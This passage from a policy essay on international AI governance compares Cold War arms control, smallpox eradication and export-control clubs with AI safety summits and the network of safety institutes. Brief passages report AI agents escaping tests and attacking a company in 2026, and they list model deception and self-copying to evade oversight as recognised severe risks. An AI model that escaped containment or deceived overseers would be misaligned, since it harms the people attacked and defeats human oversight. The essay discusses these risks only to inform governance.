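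NATO's offer would be harder to copy. The Soviet Union knew how many missiles were coming, roughly when they would arrive and what would stop the deployment. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic has named any part of the American lead that the United States would trade for a safety agreement.

A new export control could serve this purpose. For instance, the bloc could announce that in 18 months it would end Chinese companies' remote use of its most advanced chips, unless China agreed to report serious AI accidents and allow outside testing of its frontier models. If China agreed, the bloc would cancel the control and be no worse off. Existing controls are less suitable, because China has already adjusted to them and lifting them would send it more compute.

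Missiles are also much easier to bargain away than AI. Inspectors could count them and watch crews burn or crush them. An AI lead consists partly of knowledge and trained models, which people can copy and no one can reliably destroy. Chips are the closest equivalent, since they are physical objects. But the problem at Votkinsk would arise in every large data centre, because the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one.

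China would also lose more by giving up AI than the Soviet Union lost by giving up the SS-20, which had no civilian use and which it didn't need to stay safe. China wants advanced AI for its factories and hospitals as well as its army. Its nuclear weapons give it some of the security that Soviet leaders had in 1987, which might make limits on military AI acceptable. A very large American lead could take that security away, for example if AI helped the US Navy find the submarines that carry China's missiles. Accepting any limits would then be more dangerous for China, even though the lead was supposed to persuade it to negotiate.

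Finally, negotiation from strength was slow. Eight years passed between NATO's decision and the signing of the treaty, four of them after the first missiles had arrived. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. If a bloc used that time to get further ahead before making an offer, its lead could be gone by the time serious talks began. NATO avoided this risk by making its offer on the same day as its threat.

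## Working together across the Cold War divide: smallpox eradication

The missile treaty followed a threat and years of bargaining, but the United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated without threats in the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Both led hostile alliances throughout, so the case counts against the claim that blocs always prevent rivals from working together on shared dangers. During the same years, however, the Soviet Union was secretly turning the smallpox virus into a weapon.

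### A Soviet proposal and a slow start

In May 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, flew to Minneapolis for the World Health Assembly, the meeting of governments that directs the World Health Organization (WHO). The Soviet Union had stayed away for most of a decade. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history, he proposed that countries eradicate smallpox within ten years by vaccinating everyone in the places where it still spread, and he offered 25 million doses of vaccine.

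The Soviet Union stopped smallpox from spreading at home in 1936, but travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing it back. The country recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957. Zhdanov argued that countries without smallpox were spending large sums to vaccinate their people against imported cases, and that one worldwide campaign would cost less.

He also had a political motive. The historian Erez Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010) that the United States largely paid for WHO's existing malaria campaign, which had no role for the Soviets. The Assembly adopted the smallpox goal unanimously in 1959, but the American delegation showed no enthusiasm, and by the end of 1963 governments had given the smallpox account only $7,880 in cash.

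The American position changed in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT, and American epidemiologists had come to think smallpox would be easier to eradicate. President Johnson wanted a cheap way to show goodwill to poor countries while the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation. In May he promised American support for eradicating smallpox within a decade. The two superpowers never had to agree on their reasons for taking part, and at home one of Johnson's officials defended health aid by arguing that poverty and disease bred communism.

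In 1966 WHO's director-general asked for a special smallpox budget of $2.4 million. The Soviet Union supported a French proposal for about $1 million, and the United States proposed $1.4 million. Many developing countries wanted the full amount, and it passed with two votes to spare. The superpowers later supplied most of the vaccine and much of the money, but these developing countries secured a larger starting budget than either superpower had backed.

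### The campaign from 1967 to 1980

WHO put Donald A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, in charge of the new programme. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the WHO history, smallpox was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year when he began, and killing perhaps 1.5 to 2 million of them. It was spreading in 31 countries or territories that together had more than a billion inhabitants.

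The early plans relied on mass vaccination. But in some areas of India, smallpox kept spreading even after the number of recorded vaccinations had passed 80% of the population, because some vaccinations failed, some people received several, and some officials invented their figures. Henderson's staff increasingly looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. This worked quickly in western and central Africa, where the last cases occurred in 1970, and later in crowded South Asian countries.

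*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, also from the WHO history, reports that the Soviet Union gave other countries more than 1.4 billion doses directly between 1958 and 1979. The United States gave more than 190 million, mostly to western and central Africa. International spending from 1967 to 1979 came to $98 million, twice the forecast, and the infected countries spent about $200 million of their own. In 1968 alone, the United States spent or lost about $150 million protecting itself against smallpox.

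The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Scientists then spent two years checking that the disease was gone, and the World Health Assembly endorsed their conclusion in May 1980.

### Why the two sides could cooperate

CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* is a case study by two Washington research institutes looking for lessons for the United States and China. It attributes US-Soviet cooperation against smallpox to WHO's help, each superpower's own interest in eradicating the disease, and health experts' freedom from politics.

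WHO let each superpower support the programme without appearing to work for the other. Manela adds that WHO could take the credit, which neither superpower would have willingly given to its rival. But several senior WHO officials doubted that eradication was possible, and they wanted an American in charge partly so that the United States would share the blame if the programme failed.

The work was also easy to divide. The Soviet Union could make vaccine in huge quantities, while the United States could send money, vehicles and specialists. Neither needed the other's secrets to do its part, and a delay in one country did not stop work in others. Most of the roughly 150,000 health workers who took part were local people.

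The campaign's results were easy to check. Smallpox causes a distinctive rash, and people without symptoms did not pass it on, so a search team could tell whether a village still had it. WHO arranged laboratory tests of vaccine, which mattered because a 1967 survey found that some of it, even from rich countries, was too weak. International teams visited countries at least two years after their last known case. In 1974, officials in Indonesia told one team it could go anywhere, see any records and question anyone. Other countries mostly followed this example.

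Personal relations helped when something went wrong. Soviet officials had wanted a Russian to run the programme. But when Henderson asked Dmitry Venediktov, who led the Soviet delegation, to keep the vaccine coming in 1967, Venediktov replied that the Soviets had "checked you out" and would support him. When some Soviet vaccine was faulty, Henderson settled the matter privately and told his colleagues not to discuss such problems openly. Much of this comes from Henderson's recollections, and he also helped to write the WHO history. Manela thinks Henderson made the relationship sound smoother than it was, but agrees that the programme could not have succeeded without both countries.

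The vaccine had little military value. It could protect soldiers, but both superpowers already had plenty, and giving it to India or Afghanistan did not help anyone build weapons. The virus had more military value. A Moscow institute and an American laboratory shared the work of analysing samples from the field, which a government looking for strains to use in weapons would have wanted.

### The smallpox weapon

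President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, 2016) notes that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a large one. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (FAS) describes a "massive expansion" of the Soviet programme at that time and says the work continued at least into the 1990s.

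The Soviet biological weapons programme developed smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that it had stockpiled dozens of tons of smallpox and that more than 60,000 people had worked on biological weapons. Eradication made the virus more dangerous as a weapon, because governments stopped vaccinating and each new generation grew up without immunity.

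The secret work also led the Soviet Union to break its duty to report outbreaks. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three died. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report*, published an official Soviet account of the outbreak and suggested that it may have started with an open-air weapons test on a nearby island. RFE/RL reported that Petr Burgasov, a retired general and former leader of the weapons programme, had admitted, without giving a year, that a smallpox test killed civilians. Soviet leaders, starting with the KGB chief Yuri Andropov, suppressed news of the outbreak, according to *Super strain of smallpox suspected in unreported 1971 Soviet outbreak*.

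The WHO history takes its figure of 537 Soviet cases from Burgasov's published work. Some of the Soviet officials whom foreigners knew as public health experts therefore also knew about the weapons, but good relations with Soviet colleagues did not expose the programme.

The convention gave other countries no way to inspect a suspicious laboratory. A government could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and kept to this story until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

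### Two promises and no inspectors

The Soviet Union kept its promise to supply vaccine but broke its promise not to make biological weapons. The main difference was that its leaders had more to gain from cheating on weapons and were less likely to be caught. Sending weak vaccine would have gained them nothing and left smallpox on their borders, and WHO tests would probably have detected it. Secret biological weapons offered an advantage over a rival that had given up its own, with little chance of being caught.

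Even the Aralsk outbreak fits this explanation. Soviet officials hid it from WHO, but they vaccinated the town and isolated the sick because they had strong reasons to stop the disease. Eradication could succeed despite some dishonest reporting as long as each government wanted to get rid of smallpox on its own territory, whereas a weapons ban would fail if a government wanted the weapons.

The lack of inspections also made it harder for honest governments to reassure others. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of a current programme. Inspections in the 1970s might have removed one of the Soviet Union's reasons to continue its own programme, though its leaders might have wanted the weapons anyway.

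### The hotline and the nuclear accident convention

Cold War rivals also set up ways of warning each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. Each promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages quickly to its head of government, but the agreement did not require either side to report anything.

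Leaders first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked whether the Americans would help to stop the fighting. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft heading to the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. Leaders used the hotline again in later crises, including the Middle East war of 1973. It let a government explain its actions before the other side had to guess at them, though it could not prove that a message was true.

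The 1986 nuclear accident convention requires more. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet leaders told other countries nothing for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months later. If a civilian nuclear accident could send significant radiation across a border, the country responsible must immediately tell the states at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective steps it has taken. Countries may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

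The convention's record is mixed. Japan sent the IAEA information during the Fukushima disaster in 2011, although other governments complained that it came slowly. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country reported one. The convention has no penalty for staying silent, but a government that hides a large release runs the risk that its neighbours' instruments will detect it, which gives it some reason to report first.

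### Which AI risks are like smallpox

Cooperation against an AI risk can resemble smallpox eradication if both governments want to remove the danger, helping the rival gives away little, and someone can check the results. Some forms of AI misuse come close to meeting these conditions. A terrorist group that used AI to design a pathogen would endanger both China and the United States, so the two countries could share ways of screening orders for synthetic DNA and warn each other about suspicious buyers. They would have to leave out details that could help someone make the pathogen.

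Warnings about AI agents that escape from tests also fit fairly well. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, and a Chinese developer's agents could do the same to a company in either country. Describing how the agents got out and how to isolate them better would usually help a rival's safety more than its capabilities. But an accident at an AI laboratory may leave no sign that foreigners can detect, so an AI incident channel would rely more on honest reporting than the nuclear convention does. An exact description of an incident could also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Rivals would need to work out which safety research they can share without giving away too much.

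Software flaws are a harder case. Telling everyone about a flaw in shared software helps protect hospitals and banks on both sides, but an intelligence agency that knows about the flaw may want to keep it secret and use it for spying. A government would probably share the flaws it had no use for and hold back some of the most dangerous ones.

Limits on military AI, or on training extremely powerful models, look much more like the Biological Weapons Convention. A country that secretly broke such limits could gain a large advantage, and it could do the work inside ordinary data centres. A history of friendly scientific exchanges would be poor evidence that nobody was cheating, so these limits would need inspections or some other reliable verification.

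AI also attracts far more attention from presidents and companies than smallpox did. Manela thinks the campaign benefited because top leaders showed little interest once they had approved it, which left Henderson and Venediktov free to solve problems quietly. Their counterparts in AI would need clear permission to exchange warnings. A bloc could give that permission in its rules and still refuse to sell chips to China.

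## Two export-control clubs, one with the rival inside

Besides cooperating in the smallpox campaign, the superpowers cooperated from 1975 in withholding the technology for making nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports. In 1987 the United States and six allies set up a similar group for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), without the Soviet Union. Both groups still exist. Russia now belongs to both, while China belongs only to the nuclear one.

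### A nuclear group with the Soviet Union as a founder

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, and both countries had meant their exports for peaceful use. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Kissinger chose to bring the main exporters together in a small, quiet meeting instead of a large public conference.

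American officials assumed that the Soviet Union should take part from the start. It did not yet export much nuclear technology, but it could, and it had helped to sponsor the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The officials were less sure how the Soviets would feel about being the only Communist government among American allies. They thought it would help to promise that Soviet allies could join later. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976, along with four Western European countries.

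France, an American ally, was harder to recruit. It had refused to sign the treaty and did not want to look like part of a cartel. But West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France, and other exporters feared that it would sell what they refused to sell. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential.

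These promises weakened the rules. Canada wanted buyers to accept international inspections at all their nuclear sites, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. France would agree to require inspections only at sites that used the imported technology. The United States did not want to isolate France, so the guidelines of November 1975 left out full-scope safeguards. The group later went more than a decade without regular meetings, and adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

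The group now has 48 members and still decides by consensus. Each government makes its own export decisions, and nobody inspects how well it applies the guidelines. Members tell each other about certain refusals so that a buyer cannot simply try the next supplier. The Hans India's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2015) lists the factors they weigh when a state wants to join, including its ability to supply nuclear goods, its export laws and its compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a similar agreement. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes a procedure, adopted in 1993, that also requires members to agree unanimously to invite the state, so a state can do well on every factor and still not get in.

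China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. That same year, it used an exception for older agreements to justify supplying reactors to Pakistan, which did not have full-scope safeguards. According to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025), other members objected that the document China cited was not a supply agreement. They had made similar complaints about Russian exports to India. Members could object within the group but could not stop the sales.

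India's case shows that entry rules are hard to apply to a powerful friend. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from full-scope safeguards, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India promised to follow the group's guidelines, continue its halt on nuclear tests, separate its civilian and military sites, and give inspectors more access to the civilian ones. India later applied to join. Scroll.in's *NSG's draft proposal on accepting non-NPT states as members* reported that China and six other countries had blocked the application.

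Hibbs (2016), in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*, argued that the group needed a policy for candidates outside the treaty. That December the diplomat Rafael Grossi, acting for the group's chair, circulated nine draft criteria. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, Pakistan, which also wanted to join, told reporters that it preferred admission based on criteria to a system driven by commerce and politics. By 2025 the members had still not agreed to admit either country.

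### A missile group that began with allies

*The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier, 1995) traces the regime to US policies against the spread of missiles in the early 1970s, and dates the US campaign to win over the other large Western economies from late 1982. In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the regime. They agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a payload of 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. In 1992 they extended the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons.

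The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) also works by consensus, has no legal force and does not check whether its members comply. According to the MTCR, its guidelines apply equally to exports to members and non-members, and membership gives a state no right to buy anything. Any country can adopt the guidelines without joining.

As a group of Western allies, the regime could not control what other missile makers sold, so it invited some of them to join. The first new members caused little trouble, but an Arms Control Association article calls the entry of Russia in 1995 and Ukraine in 1998 "problematic". Russia attached three conditions to its promise to follow the guidelines, including that members would settle export disputes multilaterally.

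China first agreed to follow the MTCR's guidelines in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, China promised in November 2000 not to help other countries build ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, published a list of controlled exports in August 2002, and applied to join in 2004. Members rejected the application because they were concerned that Chinese companies were still supplying sensitive technology to countries such as North Korea. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* instead lists the application as still under review, so specialists disagree about whether China has had a final answer.

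India did better in the missile regime than in the nuclear group. It applied in June 2015, Italy blocked it that October, and it joined in June 2016. China could not object because it was not a member. This suggests that admitting a rival makes it harder to admit the rival's competitors later. But China was not alone in blocking India's nuclear application, and India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious problem for a group built around that treaty.

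### Did outsiders change their exports to get in?

The clearest changes came from countries that already wanted to join the West. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of entering the missile regime. The United States expected this of most newcomers, though it let Ukraine keep some Scud missiles and allowed South Korea missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres. But giving up one's own weapons is different from giving up exports.

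India committed to both groups' export guidelines in 2008 to gain access to nuclear trade, which the exemption gave it without membership. Some governments now argue that admitting India would achieve little, since it already follows the rules.

China is the most relevant case for AI, but it is hard to interpret. It stopped selling complete missile systems and tightened its controls, as the missile regime's members wanted. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) notes that China's promises came after years of American pressure, including sanctions. China applied for membership only after making most of these changes, and it did not resume selling complete missiles when the application failed, so the hope of joining was probably not its main reason for changing. Membership did not guarantee restraint either, since China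 supplied reactors to Pakistan while it was a member of the nuclear group.

Outsiders could also gain by following the rules without joining. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* explains that Israel and some other states promised the United States they would apply the missile guidelines, which exempted them from possible sanctions under American law. The important reward for these states came from the American government, not the group.

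The missile regime has been more successful at denying technology to buyers. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint missile, the Condor II, and several other countries shelved programmes. But Iran, North Korea and Pakistan kept building missiles, and North Korea became a major seller.

### What makes a state join a club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defines a club as a voluntary group whose members share the costs of producing something they all benefit from. A club works if each member gains more than it pays, no member wants to leave, and the members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply.

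Climate agreements usually lack such a penalty. A country benefits when others cut their emissions, even if it doesn't cut its own, so it is tempted to leave the cuts to them. In Nordhaus's simplest model, without penalties, the only stable groups have two or three countries. He proposes that members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. His calculations suggest that a fairly low tariff would attract many countries as long as the carbon price was no more than $50 a ton.

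The penalty for staying out can lead a state to join a club even when the burdens of membership outweigh its benefits. Suppose a state loses 5 by joining, perhaps because it has to pass new laws and give up some exports, and gains 3 from membership. Joining is then worth −2, which is still better than staying out if exclusion is worth −4. But if a rival club offers benefits worth 3 to states that stay out, staying out is worth −1 and becomes the better choice.

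| | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for outsiders | −2 | 0 | Stay out |
| Exclusion costs 4 | −2 | −4 | Join |
| Exclusion costs 4, rival club offers 3 | −2 | −1 | Stay out |

In general, a state joins if the benefits plus the penalty exceed the cost of joining plus the rival's offer. In the last row, the club could win the state back by raising the penalty above 5 or cutting the cost of joining below 4. A higher penalty may hurt the members too. A bloc that refuses to sell AI chips, for example, loses revenue and gives outsiders a reason to make their own. Asking less of new members avoids this, but it works only if the club can drop some demands without giving up its purpose.

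The example also assumes that a state that makes the required changes is certain to be admitted. Suppose it must change its laws first and then wait for a vote, with no rival club on offer. If it thinks its chance of admission is *q*, making the changes is worth −5 + 3*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 7*q* − 9. That is better than staying out without making them, which is worth −4, only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Under a consensus rule, if each of 35 members had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the applicant's chance of admission would be about 70%, just below that threshold. Written criteria and a clear decision rule can therefore attract members without any increase in benefits or penalties.

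Nordhaus's club wants every country to join, because each new member cuts emissions. An AI bloc trying to stay ahead of China would not want China to join, so his theory is a better guide to how a bloc might spread safety rules than to how it might use a technological lead.

### Three possible ways into an AI club

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed AI design of this kind. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether they had adopted common safety standards and could enforce them. Certified countries could then ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell chips to those countries. They could also make these bans a condition of certification, so that a government would have to make a special effort to avoid punishing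 a violator.

The standards might require licences for training runs above a set amount of compute, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect their own countries' companies, so foreign inspectors would not see commercial secrets. The organisation could do the technical monitoring for small countries that asked.

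Aviation already works this way. The United States can bar airlines from countries that do not meet international safety standards, and China recognises foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the same standards. The international body that fights money laundering also assesses countries against published recommendations. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with these in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they say it is hard to tell how much the body has reduced money laundering.

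China could in principle qualify for certification. The written criteria would concern safety regulation, not the political system, and Trager and colleagues expect that China could build capable regulators. They leave open who would run the organisation. They suggest a board with seats for leading AI states, other states and independent experts, but warn that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation.

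One serious obstacle is that other governments would have to believe Chinese regulators' reports about Chinese labs, and Chinese officials would have to believe American regulators' reports about American labs. Another is that certification would probably not be enough to obtain chips, because Trager and colleagues expect exporters to apply other conditions. In the worked example, if exclusion meant a loss of 4 for China and half of that loss remained after it joined, joining would be worth −4, the same as staying out. The promise of certification would therefore give China little reason to join unless certification removed most of the restrictions.

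The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has an AI treaty that other countries can join. The United States, Japan, Canada and eight other non-members helped to negotiate it and may sign. China did not take part, so it would need an invitation. According to a Council of Europe procedural note (2025), a country seeking an invitation normally sends a letter from its foreign minister, the Council's secretariat consults the member states and the treaty's parties, and the parties must then agree unanimously. An invitation lasts five years.

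No one can use this route yet, because the treaty has not entered into force. According to the Council of Europe, entry into force requires five ratifications, three of them from its own member states. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 21 signatories by October 2026, but only the European Union had ratified the treaty.

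The treaty's duties are public, but it has no criteria for deciding whom to invite. China would probably object to some of the duties, such as guarding against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges (Council of Europe, 2024). Even if China's leaders accepted these duties, any one party could block an invitation. China would also gain little by joining, since the treaty offers no chips or market access. The treaty would do little about catastrophic AI risk, because it excludes national defence, lets governments exempt work that protects national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use.

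Amodei's coalition offers more valuable benefits, but it has no written criteria or decision rule. His condition on AI-powered repression would also rule out China under its present system of government. Of these three designs, only certification gives China a realistic chance of joining, and no government has set it up.

### The case for keeping a group closed

Trager and colleagues also see advantages in a club of aligned countries. With fewer members, it could start sooner. Its members would share more information, and would more readily trust each other's judgement when they could not share it. Trager and colleagues think the main drawback is that other countries would be less likely to see the rules as legitimate or follow them.

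The nuclear group's experience supports the argument about trust. Reitmann reports that its members have shared less information as their relations have worsened, because governments do not want to give sensitive details to competitors. Without this information, members may apply the rules differently, which helps buyers find gaps. An AI group would face the same problem if, for instance, a member discovered a way to make a widely used model give instructions for a biological weapon. That member would want to warn its allies quickly, but might hesitate if the warning also went to a rival's intelligence service.

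The evidence on speed is less favourable to closed groups, because the nuclear suppliers agreed quickly even with a rival among them. The United States approached the Soviet Union about nuclear exports in October 1974, and the seven founders finished their guidelines in November 1975. The seven allies in the missile regime took more than four years. The nuclear founders did have a head start, because an earlier committee had drawn up a list of sensitive goods, and India's test had given them a reason to hurry.

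Excluding rivals from a group does not remove vetoes either. France kept full-scope safeguards out of the nuclear guidelines, and Italy delayed India's entry to the missile regime. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests letting a majority or two-thirds of members decide some questions. An AI group could vote on admissions this way, whether or not it included China.

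Outsiders have long complained that both groups act like cartels, but Reitmann finds little evidence that export controls hold back peaceful trade. In 2022 the controls covered about 2% of the European Union's exports and blocked 0.04%. Controls on AI chips could cause more resentment, because almost every country wants AI for its ordinary economy, while few want missile parts.

The strongest reason to include a rival is that it could otherwise sell what the members refuse to sell. This was why the nuclear exporters needed France. A closed group of chip-producing countries can restrict advanced chips without China's help, but not AI models, because Chinese developers release capable ones that anyone can download. An agreement not to publicly release models that could help terrorists make biological weapons would need China as a member. The nuclear group suggests that rivals can agree on such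 rules, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited what other countries could obtain without either having to fall behind the other.

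## China in the AI safety summits, and outside the network of safety institutes

The first international summit on AI safety included China, much as the founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had included the Soviet Union. A year later, nine countries and the European Union launched a network for testing AI models and left China out. The summits and the network then continued side by side, so we can compare what governments achieved with China and without it.

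### The argument over inviting China to Bletchley Park

Britain held the summit in November 2023 to discuss the most serious risks from frontier AI. According to HuffPost UK, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended China's invitation by arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while excluding one of the leading AI countries.

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that some of the strongest critics belonged to the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued in her letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, that the Chinese government saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". According to The Independent, she also thought no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything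 agreed at such a summit. This second objection would have mattered more if the summit had been negotiating a binding treaty.

Sunak believed that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power, but he limited China's participation. Asian Lite (2023) reported that Chinese officials could attend both days of the summit but not a second-day meeting on safety and security risks.

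China signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), along with the United States and Britain. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill judged afterwards that Sunak had withstood the controversy over China's attendance.

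Britain and the United States also announced the first two AI safety institutes at the summit. These are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain then asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on AI safety, and Chinese scientists were among the report's advisers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), traces China's later institute to this summit.

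### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China joined the talks but signed none of the governments' texts. On the first day, the leaders of the United States, eight of its allies, Singapore and the European Union agreed on a statement about AI safety science, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the statement, the Bletchley declaration's "internationally inclusive network" became a network "among key partners". The leaders also said they were following up a Bletchley session on safety testing, probably the one that Chinese officials could not attend.

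On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific about the dangers than governments had been at Bletchley. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could help terrorists get chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to define thresholds for such risks. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. Its reasons are unclear. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed, so the wording did not deter all non-democratic governments.

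China signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. France and India co-chaired the summit, which had a broader agenda than the earlier ones. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) concentrates on access to AI, energy use and jobs. It credits the earlier summits with strengthening cooperation on safety, but its own commitments on risk go little further than protecting the integrity of information and making AI more transparent. The American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech at the summit.

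All three governments, along with Russia and Iran, endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi. The signatories supported "industry-led voluntary measures" on security and a voluntary collection of testing tools (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by an American think tank, points out that the declaration did not mention frontier AI.

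China sent a vice-minister of science to the New Delhi summit, but its delegation was smaller than the one it sent to Paris, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that its vice-dean took part in several rounds of preparatory talks and made recommendations on the final documents, so TIME overstated when it called China "all but absent". The American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright.

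| Summit | China | United States | Britain | All signatories | The gravest risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | 28 countries and the EU | Possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed | 27 countries and the EU | Help with weapons, escape from human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Brief reference to earlier summits |
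| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No mention of frontier AI |

The summit with the most signatories produced the weakest text on frontier risks, and China did not sign the most specific text. However, China had accepted the Bletchley summit's warning about catastrophic harm, and the weaker language in Paris and New Delhi had causes unrelated to China. The hosts had other priorities, and the American government was openly hostile to global rules.

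### Ten members and three joint tests

The leaders' plan from Seoul became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to the launch announcement from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which chaired it. They wanted to do safety research, agree on good ways of testing models and interpreting the results, and share information with other countries.

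The announcement gave no conditions for joining. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Germany and Italy were potential members because they had signed the leaders' statement in Seoul, but that American officials then named Kenya, which had not signed it, as the last member for the time being. India set up an institute in January 2025 and was still not listed as a member in July 2026. The network therefore has no published process for joining, even for friendly countries. China had no national institute in November 2024, so there was also no obvious Chinese body to invite.

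The network's members finished their first joint test before the San Francisco meeting. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the test, which used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts instead of relying on a text it had been given. Small differences in how the institutes ran a test could affect the results, so two governments could test the same model in good faith and still disagree about it.

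Nine members took part in the second exercise, but the United States did not. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how they tested whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages. Singapore's institute ran the tests for every language. Both people and an AI model judged the answers, so the institutes could see how well automated judging worked. The main product was a common method for later tests by institutes in different countries.

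The same nine then tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages and used two other models as judges. People also assessed the agents' behaviour, but they could see the AI judges' verdicts as they worked, so their agreement with those verdicts is weaker evidence that automated judging is reliable.

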